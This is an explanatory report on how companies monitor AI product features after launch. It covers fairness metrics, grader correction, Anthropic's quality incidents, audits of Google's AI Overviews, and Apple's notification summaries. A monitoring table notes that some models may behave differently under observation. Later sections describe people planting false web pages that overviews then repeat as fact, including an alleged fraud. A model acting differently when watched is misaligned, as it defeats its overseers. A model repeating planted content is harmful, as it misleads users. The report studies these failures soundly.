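# Bias, hallucination and limited explainability in AI product features after launch

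## What goes wrong in AI product features, and how companies watch for it

An AI feature is a function inside a product whose output comes from a trained model, a program that has learned its behaviour from examples. Some features are generative, meaning they write text or make images. For example, many search engines now show a short answer, written by a model for that query, above their links. Other features are predictive, meaning they score or rank. A credit score uses an applicant's debts and payment history to estimate how likely they are to repay, and lenders approve or refuse applications partly based on it.

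The best-known fault in generative features is hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It happens because language models produce likely text, which may not be true. A related fault is the ungrounded answer, which is not fully supported by the sources it links to. Such an answer may still be correct. For example, a search summary can give a museum's real opening hours but link to a page that never mentions them.

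Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or points of view, where the task does not justify the difference. Most disputes are about whether the task does justify it. Few people would object to a lender refusing applicants with heavy debts. But if the lender's model refused women more often than men with the same finances, the task would not justify the difference.

Limited explainability means that nobody can get a usable explanation of why the system produced a particular output. The person asking might be a user or a regulator, and is quite often someone at the company itself. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. Some methods estimate how much each input moved a score, but a refused applicant can still receive a plausible reason that had little to do with the refusal.

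### Why tests before launch miss these faults

Companies test features before release and catch many problems, but they do so under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes a basic difficulty, which is that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. One correct answer in testing therefore does not guarantee that the next user will get a correct answer.

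Real requests also differ from test questions because people misspell names, build false assumptions into what they ask, and leave things out. A test set made only of complete questions would miss failures caused by missing details. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives an example from its health assistant, Copilot Health. A user who describes calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, and an answer that is factually correct for the question as typed could then be unsafe for that user.

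An AI feature can also get worse because something changes after launch. The company may swap in a new model, publishers may rewrite the web pages behind a search summary, or a recession may change who applies for credit. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls the result silent failure. The system stays available and returns valid-looking responses while its accuracy or fairness gets worse. Ordinary software monitoring doesn't detect this because it looks for crashes and slow responses.

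Averages are especially likely to hide bias. A chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly might be right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 77% of the time for the remaining tenth, perhaps those who write in a less common language. Testers will miss this gap unless they split the results by group and have enough test questions from each one.

Inaccurate explanations can pass tests because a tester can easily check that a stated reason appears and reads sensibly. Checking that it is the true reason is much harder, because the tester has to examine how the model reached its output. A new version of the model can also make a previously accurate explanation wrong.

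### Two measures of bias, and why they conflict

If a lender approves 50 of 100 loan applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio between them is 0.6. Equal treatment by this measure would give a ratio of 1. American employers have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The National Law Review explains that the rule developed around hiring procedures, and that the analysis behind it is a statistical method for comparing outcomes, separate from the legal theories of discrimination for which it is used.

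The rule's official standing in the United States has recently weakened. In 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, were unconstitutional. According to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), the agency approved a final rule in December rescinding its decades-old guidelines on employee selection and adverse impact. Companies can still use the ratio as a measurement.

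The ratio does not measure whether the decisions were right. A second measure compares error rates between groups. For example, a lender might refuse 5 of the 50 people in group A who would have repaid a loan, and 9 of the 30 in group B. The rates of wrongful refusal would be 10% and 30%, a difference of 20 percentage points. For a chatbot, the errors could be false answers, with questions grouped by language.

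This measure is hard to use in lending because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Naveed and colleagues list this among the common obstacles to monitoring, since the true outcomes of a system's decisions often arrive late or never, and sometimes the system's own action prevents them.

The two measures can also conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group for whom the outcome in question is true. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A would repay, and 30 of the 100 in group B. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. Its error rates would be zero for both groups, so the difference between them would also be zero, but its selection ratio would be 0.6. To raise the ratio to 1, the lender would have to approve 20 people in group B who would default, refuse 20 in group A who would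 repay, or do some of both, and the error rates would then differ between the groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If future repayers get the same average score in both groups, and future defaulters do too, then the group with the larger share of repayers will have a higher average score overall.

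A realistic, imperfect model creates a further conflict. If it approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, its error rates are equal. In group A it approves 50 people, 40 of whom (80%) repay. In group B it approves 38, 24 of whom (about 63%) repay, so approval is a less reliable sign of repayment in group B. The lender could raise group B's repayment rate among approved applicants to 80% by approving only 6 of its 70 future defaulters instead of 14, but the rate of wrongful approval would then be about 9% in group B and 20% in group A.

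Berk and colleagues (2017) state in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that when base rates differ between groups and perfect prediction is impossible, no system can have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions. They leave the choice between the two to the people with a stake in the decisions. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives one side less weight, arguing against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. A company's claim that its feature is unbiased, or an accusation that it is biased, therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

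### The cycle after launch

Because launch tests miss so much, companies also monitor production traffic, the real requests that users send and the responses they get. Two incidents at the AI developer Anthropic show how this works in practice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made responses from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes that had a similar effect on Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in March and April 2026. These were general losses of quality, which are easier to notice than a subtle bias, so they probably make monitoring look somewhat more effective than it is.

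In a **staged release**, the company first gives the feature to a small group. Microsoft, for example, opened its office agent Copilot Cowork to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to all customers in June. This approach limits the damage from a bad release and reveals frequent or obvious faults, but it is poor at catching rare faults and those that depend on conditions the small group never meets. Anthropic's normal process in 2025 included small first deployments, spot checks and standard tests, but these missed a routing error introduced on 5 August. The error at first sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. Percentages of requests can also understate how many people a fault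 affects. In this case, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

Companies can compare two versions of a feature on live users with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the old version and some to the new. Microsoft used this method for a web agent that answers customers' product questions, and kept the option to pause a change or roll it back. Because assignment is random, the test is a good way to find out whether the new version caused a difference in something the company records, such as complaints or repeated questions. It does not detect falsehoods that users believe, since these don't show up in such records, or faults that both versions share, since these don't produce a difference. It also can't reveal differences between groups of users unless the company knows who belongs to which group. Participants in NIST's workshops said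 that they lacked this information or could not see how to collect it without identifying people.

**Sampling of outputs.** Reviewers read a selection of real responses. This is the most direct way to find hallucinations if the reviewers know the subject, but a sample can easily miss rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 500 answers will include no such error about 61% of the time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey with case studies of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), found that 74% of respondents relied on human checks. Some teams sent outputs with low confidence scores to experts and also drew a random sample from those with high scores. The random sample matters because a hallucination can have a high confidence score. Privacy controls can also limit review. Anthropic's controls restrict when engineers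 may read conversations that users have not reported, and this slowed its investigation in 2025.

**Automated graders.** A grader is a model that judges the outputs of another model at a scale people cannot check by hand. Graders make it possible to examine very large numbers of answers, but they make mistakes of their own, and the mistakes do not average out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a grader that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If *θ* is the true share of correct answers, the share that this grader passes will be, on average,

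0.9*θ* + 0.3(1 − *θ*) = 0.3 + 0.6*θ*.

A feature that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The score matches the feature's actual accuracy only at 75%. It also understates changes, so a ten-point fall in accuracy lowers the score by only six points.

Companies can correct the score by having people label a sample of answers, estimating the grader's two error rates from it, and reversing the formula, which here means subtracting 0.3 from the score and dividing by 0.6. The sample has to be fairly large. In one of the cases Lee and colleagues plot, about 200 human-labelled answers are needed before the uncertainty interval is less than ten points wide.

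*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that even a corrected score can mislead when a company compares two versions, because the grader may accept wrong answers from one version more often. For example, an old version might be right 80% of the time and a new one 78%, but the new one writes more persuasively, so the grader accepts 40% of its wrong answers instead of 30%. The new version's raw score is 79%. Correcting it with the grader's error rates on the old version raises it to about 82%, which makes the worse version look better. A groundedness check has another limitation. It compares an answer with its sources, so it will pass a falsehood that the sources contain.

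**User reports.** In both of Anthropic's incidents, users noticed the problems before the company detected them through testing. One of the 2026 bugs, which made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, had passed human and automated code review, several layers of testing and use by the company's own staff. However, it takes time to confirm a problem from user reports. In both incidents Anthropic at first found the reports hard to tell from the usual complaints, and in 2025 about a month passed between the first bug and its fix. Reports are also unrepresentative. One workshop participant told NIST that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A user who does not recognise a hallucination will not report it, and someone refused credit sees only one decision, which cannot show a pattern of bias.

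**Outside audits.** Researchers, journalists or regulators can put the same questions to a feature many times, or submit requests that differ only in a name or a place, and publish what they find. These tests can expose falsehoods and unequal treatment that a company has overlooked or does not want to publicize. Auditors cannot tell how often real users encounter a fault without access to production traffic. Their results also become outdated quickly, and participants in NIST's workshops complained that third-party evaluations are often one-off events.

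**Incident review.** After someone finds a fault, the company tries to work out its cause, and this can uncover problems that tests were not designed to find. Anthropic traced one of its 2025 bugs to an earlier repair. Engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but removing it exposed a deeper error that it had been hiding. Reviews cover only reported incidents, which may not be representative. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The most common subjects were malicious use, dangerous weapons and command injection (smuggling instructions into a system). Security researchers look for these problems, but an ordinary error such as a wrong date in a summary is unlikely to be reported this way.

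When an AI feature goes wrong, a company can fix the cause, restrict the feature by switching it off for some topics or users, or roll it back to an earlier version. Rollback is usually the quickest. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic shipped an instruction telling Claude Code to keep its answers short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Rollback works only if an earlier version was better, so it doesn't help when the cause is a changed web page or a bias that was there from the start. None of the three remedies helps people who have already acted on a false answer or been refused a loan, unless the company finds them.

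### What NIST found

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) centrally finds that no accepted standard specifies which of these steps a company should take, or how often. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, industry and civil society, and one with 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the staff expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87. The report divides monitoring into six categories.

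| Category | What it asks | Problems raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable reference answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Records scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Are outputs good, and is the system transparent to people? | Little research on how users and systems affect each other; feedback is a burden to collect |
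| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | Some models may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Complicated, shifting policy; little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Hallucination fits most naturally under functionality, and explanation under human factors. Bias could come under compliance where a law forbids it and under large-scale impacts where no law does. One participant asked how anyone would notice that an adverse event was harming certain groups more than others.

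All six categories lack agreed methods. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do once a monitor had flagged something odd. Information about failures is also poorly shared. The public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, companies have little incentive to report, and a model's developer may not know how the firms that build on it are using it. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. These findings are evidence of what practitioners find difficult. The report does not measure how often each gap causes a fault to be missed, or recommend a method.

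Other research suggests that the practitioners' accounts are accurate. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how people evaluate products built on language models, cites earlier work on teams at Microsoft in which only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc. Many commercial monitoring tools exist, but there is little evidence that they work. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it, and only nine tested it on a live system. On bias, 17 sources in the same review offer some support for monitoring fairness and related concerns, but the review still counts fairness among the things that companies rarely monitor.

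## Google's AI Overviews: measuring wrong answers from outside

An AI Overview is a short answer, written by a version of Google's Gemini model, that appears above the ordinary search results. The feature launched in the United States in May 2024. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had more than two billion monthly users in over 200 countries by mid-2025. Only Google can see the production traffic, but anyone can type in a question and check the answer. Several groups have done this with thousands of questions at a time.

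### How Google makes an overview, and where errors enter

Google first decides whether a search should get an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the company aims to show one where it would add something to the ordinary results and where confidence in the answer is high. Google is cautious about showing one on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but does not publish its criteria. If the search qualifies, Google's systems find relevant pages, the model writes a summary that draws on them, and the overview includes links to supporting pages. Google expects this design to reduce hallucination, because the model can take facts from a page instead of relying on what it learned in training.

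Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Outsiders also cannot see which passages the model received, so they cannot be sure that an answer came from the pages it links to.

Some errors start with a bad source. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a search for when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. One of the three links led to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that gave no opening date, and another led to a travel blog that was inexact about the date. The third led to a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

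The model can also misread a good source. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as a member, but the overview stated that there was no record of his induction. Anyone who followed the link could have found the mistake, but in a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

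A third kind of error comes from text that somebody has planted. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, wrote a post on his personal website naming himself the winner of an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited his victory. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his site gets little traffic and that he ran the test after a tip that people were doing this all over the internet. The overview reported its source accurately, so a groundedness check would have passed it.

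Google replied that its AI features have the same spam protections as the rest of search, and that most such examples are searches people wouldn't actually make. The second point is fair for Germain's hot dog page, which had little competition because nobody else had written about the subject. But people do search for private individuals and small businesses, and there may be very few pages about them too. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, September 2026) reported an FBI allegation that an Oregon man had used manipulated overviews to pass as a professional American football player. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

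### The Oumi analysis

Oumi, a start-up that offers tools for building and checking AI models, made the best-known measurement at the request of The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. The first round was in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and the second was in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3.

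A program entered each question, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages it linked to. An OpenAI model then compared the overview with the reference answer. A second grader, Oumi's HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

The Star reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two rounds. But the share of correct answers that were ungrounded, meaning that their links did not fully support them, also rose, from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40% (Oumi's own figure for February is 39%).

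Oumi doesn't know why groundedness got worse. It suggests that newer models which reason before answering may hallucinate more. Longer answers could also have contributed, because a single unsupported claim makes a whole overview ungrounded. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, 59% of five-claim overviews would be fully supported, but only 35% of ten-claim overviews. The check compared each overview only with the exact passages that the links pointed to, so a fact further down the same page could count as unsupported.

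Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers a version with about a quarter of the questions and checked answers. Oumi responded that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points.

If flaws in the benchmark accounted for three percentage points of the measured errors, true accuracy would be 94% instead of 91%, and the error rate would fall by a third, from 9% to 6%. Such flaws cast less doubt on the improvement between October and February, because Oumi used the same questions and reference answers both times. They hardly affect the finding on groundedness, which depends on the linked passages.

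Google is also right that the questions are unusual, but this could bias the result in either direction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA's makers kept questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so it is harder than a random set of factual questions. But they designed it for models without internet access, and a search engine makes some of the questions much easier. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 working alone was wrong 28% of the time. SimpleQA also leaves out requests for advice, where an answer can mislead by omitting something. The 9% is therefore best read as an error rate for fairly obscure factual questions. It can't show whether overviews leave people better or worse informed because, as The Decoder points out, Oumi did not test what users would have learned from ordinary search results.

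### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Auditors can correct an observed error rate for the grader's mistakes in the same way as an accuracy score, and the correction matters a great deal when most answers are right. If *s* is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of right answers that it wrongly flags, then

true error rate = (observed error rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

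For example, if a hypothetical grader catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of right ones, an observed error rate of 9% implies a true rate of (0.09 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 6.9%. Of 1,000 answers, 69 would be wrong, and the grader would catch about 62 of them. It would also flag about 28 of the 931 right answers, so nearly a third of its 90 flags would be false alarms.

The false-alarm rate has the larger effect here because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. The true error rate would be 10% if the grader made no false alarms, and 3.6% if it wrongly flagged 6% of right answers. The correction also changes the trend. With the original invented grader, October's observed 15% becomes 13.8%, so the true error rate would have halved between the rounds, while the observed rate fell by two-fifths.

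Oumi checked its graders by hand on a small sample and says it allowed for their errors. For HallOumi, it reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 accurate overviews. Even if a grader makes no false positives in 25 independent checks, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 11%. The 3% figure suggests that Oumi counted individual claims, which would give it more data, but claims from the same overview are not fully independent. Oumi published no error rates for the other grader, which produced the accuracy figures.

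*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of health answers, shows how large the correction can be. A public version of HallOumi labelled 52.9% of the cited statements unsupported. Two people then checked 100 statements. HallOumi had flagged 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported, but also 16 of the 67 that they considered supported. The formula reduces the unsupported share to 43.3%, which puts the supported share at 56.7%. Because the hand-checked sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the supported share runs from 45% to 69%. The uncorrected interval, 46% to 48%, was narrower because it did not account for HallOumi's mistakes.

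### Are there tens of millions of errors an hour?

The Star repeats a claim that overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions.

Not every search produces an overview. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found overviews on 51.5% of 5,000 real queries in December 2025. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found overviews on only 13.7%. The gap is largely due to the kinds of search in each sample. Trending searches are often short keywords, and over half of those in the second study were about sport. Searches in that study that were phrased as questions got an overview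 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest.

The share of all Google searches that get an overview is probably between the two results. The higher figure is probably too high because it comes from a list of distinct queries, which counts a rare question as much as the name of a website that millions of people type in. Searches for a particular website are less likely to get an overview. The table below shows the number of wrong overviews an hour under different assumptions. The 2% column is an arbitrary low guess, since nobody outside Google knows the error rate for ordinary searches.

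| Searches that get an overview | 2% wrong | 6.9% wrong | 9% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 1.6 million | 5.4 million | 7 million |
| 51.5% | 5.9 million | 20 million | 26 million |
| 100% | 11 million | 39 million | 51 million |

"Millions an hour" is therefore a reasonable estimate. "Tens of millions" is possible only if overviews appear on a large share of searches and their error rate is not far below the benchmark's. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. A 9% error rate would produce that many if half of all searches got an overview.

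These totals count a wrong museum date and dangerous medical advice equally, and they include answers that nobody read or believed. Individual errors can still have legal consequences for Google. A German court has held the company liable for false overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### Measurements since February 2026

Two more audits have appeared since Oumi's second round, and their results differ considerably on how well the links support the answers. Xu and colleagues split the overviews from their trending searches into 98,020 claims and had a model compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. They found 11.0% of claims unsupported. Most of these did not appear on any cited page, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page.

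Some of the apparent errors came from how the audit collected pages. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites. If those pages had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would have been about 5.3%. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category matched their sources, mainly because weather forecasts had changed by the time the program collected the pages.

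Agnoli and colleagues collected their overviews in September 2026, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by physicians. Besides the cited statements that lacked support, they found that 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no link. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

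| Audit | Searches | Text that had to support the claim | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | SimpleQA questions | The linked passages | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Any page cited in the overview | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions | A page cited for that statement | 57% of statements, after correction |

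Much of the gap between the results in this table probably comes from the choice of grader and the rules about which text can support a claim, so it would be a mistake to read the table as a rise and then a fall. Subject matter doesn't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for almost 95% of claims in their own health category, though it contained only 74 overviews. The length of the HealthBench questions explains little. When Agnoli and colleagues looked only at short, single questions, the uncorrected share of supported statements rose only from 47% to 50%. Developers' own hallucination rates have a similar problem of competing definitions.

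The audits' results look more alike when counted by whole overview. The overviews in the trending study contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues could check had at least one unsupported claim. This is close to the 56% of correct answers that Oumi found ungrounded.

Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether well-supported overviews gave better medical answers, and found no relationship. Overviews without links scored about as well as those with them. The web pages may be poor or outdated, the model may answer mostly from its training, or the system may find links to fit an answer it has already written. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the system finds links after writing the answer, they do not show how it reached that answer, although they may still help a user check it.

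Marking with the physicians' schemes found errors that a general check for factual errors had missed. For 2,065 of the overviews, the scheme listed a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim. Among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% did. However, a model did the marking, and the schemes were designed for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than overviews. This difference in length probably lowered the scores for completeness.

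### Removing bad answers one query at a time

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health information, including about liver blood tests. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, the newspaper found that the overviews listed numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A person with serious liver disease could compare their results with these numbers, conclude they were healthy and put off treatment.

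Google removed the overviews for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Those searches then showed short excerpts from ordinary results. But the British Liver Trust found that slightly different wording, such as "lft reference range", still produced the misleading summaries, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Google does not comment on individual removals, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

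Google defended the answers in general, telling Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. This could well be true without answering the criticism. A reference range can be correct for one group of patients but misleading for the person reading it, and the overview would still pass an accuracy test and a groundedness check. Omissions like this appear to be common. Agnoli and colleagues attributed 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost in the physicians' marking to missing content and 11% to false statements.

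Google had responded more broadly to the errors at launch in 2024. Overviews had given absurd advice, such as adding glue to pizza, and users widely shared screenshots, some of them fake. Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* reports that the company defended the feature as typically accurate but made "more than a dozen technical improvements" to its systems.

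Removing an overview for an exact query is quick and cannot make other answers worse, so it is a sensible first step when an answer might hurt somebody. But it is weak as a lasting fix, because people can ask the same thing in many ways. Grossman and colleagues tested 1,000 natural questions and keyword versions of them, and overviews appeared for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. A patient who copies an abbreviation from a lab report is therefore quite likely to get an overview even if Google has blocked the full question.

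This kind of removal can also make a fault look fixed when it isn't. An auditor who reran the two published queries would find no misleading overview and might conclude that the fault was completely fixed. A better test would use dozens of new wordings, including abbreviations and misspellings, and measure how many still produced the bad answer. It should also run each wording more than once, because Grossman and colleagues found that overviews vary more than ordinary results between identical searches.

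Google could instead switch off overviews for a whole topic. Agnoli and colleagues recommend this for health questions that are too complex or risky, but users would also lose good answers. In their study, 94.9% of overviews on questions that called for an emergency referral directed the user to care with appropriate urgency. Google had evidently not adopted a broad restriction by September 2026, when overviews appeared for 96.4% of the study's health questions.

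A narrower fix would add the missing context, for example by requiring any overview that gives a liver-test range to mention that normal values depend on the patient and the laboratory. Google would also need a way to find similar omissions before a newspaper does. Hu and colleagues offer one in their audit of 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. When an overview and a featured snippet, a passage that Google copies from a web page, appeared on the same results page, they compared the two and found them inconsistent in 33% of cases. This comparison needs no reference answers, so Google could use it to choose which overviews its clinicians should read first. It would miss any case where the snippet left out the same warning.

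## Apple's notification summaries: withdrawn and brought back

Google can read every AI Overview it publishes because its own servers produce them. Apple's notification summaries come from a small model on the user's device, so Apple normally doesn't see the alerts or the summaries.

Notification summaries are part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. When several alerts from an app accumulate, an AI model rewrites them as a single line with a few words about each. The model has roughly three billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), which is small enough to run on a phone. News summaries appeared next to the publisher's logo, and at first only a small icon showed that Apple's software had written them.

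### How short alerts became false headlines

News alerts are already short when they reach the phone. In December 2024, a BBC News alert reported an angry outburst outside court by Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, and called him a "CEO shooting suspect". Apple's feature falsely summarized this as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The BBC acknowledged that the rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

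The original alert had fewer than twenty words. "Shooting" was part of a label for the suspect, and the model seems to have treated the word as describing something he did. The full article would have ruled out that reading, but the model was given only the alert.

Apple's summaries contained two more errors on 3 January 2025. One said the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, hours before the final was played. He had won his semi-final the night before. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* also shows a summary from the BBC Sport app that correctly said Littler was in the final, but added that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story appears to have been about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva. The model kept the nationality and apparently supplied a much more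 famous name, perhaps because Nadal appeared far more often in its training data.

In November, Apple's feature had reportedly shortened a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". As in the Littler error, the model summarised a step towards an event as the event itself.

heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* argues that Apple could solve the problem only by letting the model read more, either inside the apps or by following links, which would be hard to combine with its privacy aims. More text would probably help, but these particular errors were detectable without it. Each summary made a claim that its alert did not support, so a good groundedness check could have caught them on the phone. That is an easier problem than the planted hot-dog championship, where the source itself was false.

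### What Apple changed

The BBC complained to Apple about the summaries in December 2024, the week the feature launched in the UK. Apple replied on 6 January. It promised an update within weeks that would make clearer when text was a summary, and encouraged users to report unexpected summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. Before the update arrived, a summary of Washington Post alerts falsely stated that Pete Hegseth had been fired and that Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio had been confirmed, according to Straight Arrow's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*.

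On 16 January Apple went further than it had promised and switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, its phone operating system. MacRumors (2025) reported that the public version followed on 27 January. By then, more than a month had passed since the BBC's complaint, and owners still had to install the update to get the change.

Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and for the public that September, although the BBC had asked it not to. The table lists what users could see separately from what changed in the model.

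| Version | Labels and warnings | Apps covered | Documented model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.1 (2024) | Small icon | All categories | First version |
| iOS 18.3 (January 2025) | Italic text; a warning in Settings about errors | News and entertainment removed | None in the release notes |
| iOS 26 (September 2025) | Red warning when enabling news summaries; a permanent caption on each one | News and entertainment restored | New generation of on-device model |

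MacRumors' *Here Are Apple's Full Release Notes for iOS 18.3* (2025) lists a way to manage the summaries from the lock screen. iOS 26 displays a red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* also describes a one-time prompt that lets users turn off summaries for the relevant app.

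Accounts differ on whether news summaries were on by default, which matters because many people never change a default. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes an Ars Technica report that users had to choose whether to enable each of three app categories. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* says that news summaries came on automatically with Apple Intelligence.

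Apple did change the model, and its technical report on the new generation, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), says that the on-device model matched or surpassed open models of similar size in public benchmarks and human evaluations. Those results don't show how often it summarizes a notification incorrectly. A month after the public release, Ryan Christoffel wrote in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* that Apple had not been forthcoming about what was different. He had found about one bad summary a week in iOS 18 but could not recall any since the feature returned, and he had found no public reports of new errors.

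The lack of new scandals is some evidence of improvement, because more people had capable phones by then and publishers had good reason to look for mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about errors in private messages, which rarely reach the press. Some summaries in the test version also didn't make sense. heise online reported one that read "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence".

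Apple introduced another generation of models in 2026, and iOS 27 was out by September. Apple reports that its human graders preferred the new version of the small on-device model on 45.6% of general text prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3%. The graders assessed truthfulness along with presentation and instruction following, but the published figure combines them. The results for individual features cover voices and dictation but not notification summaries.

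### What Apple can see

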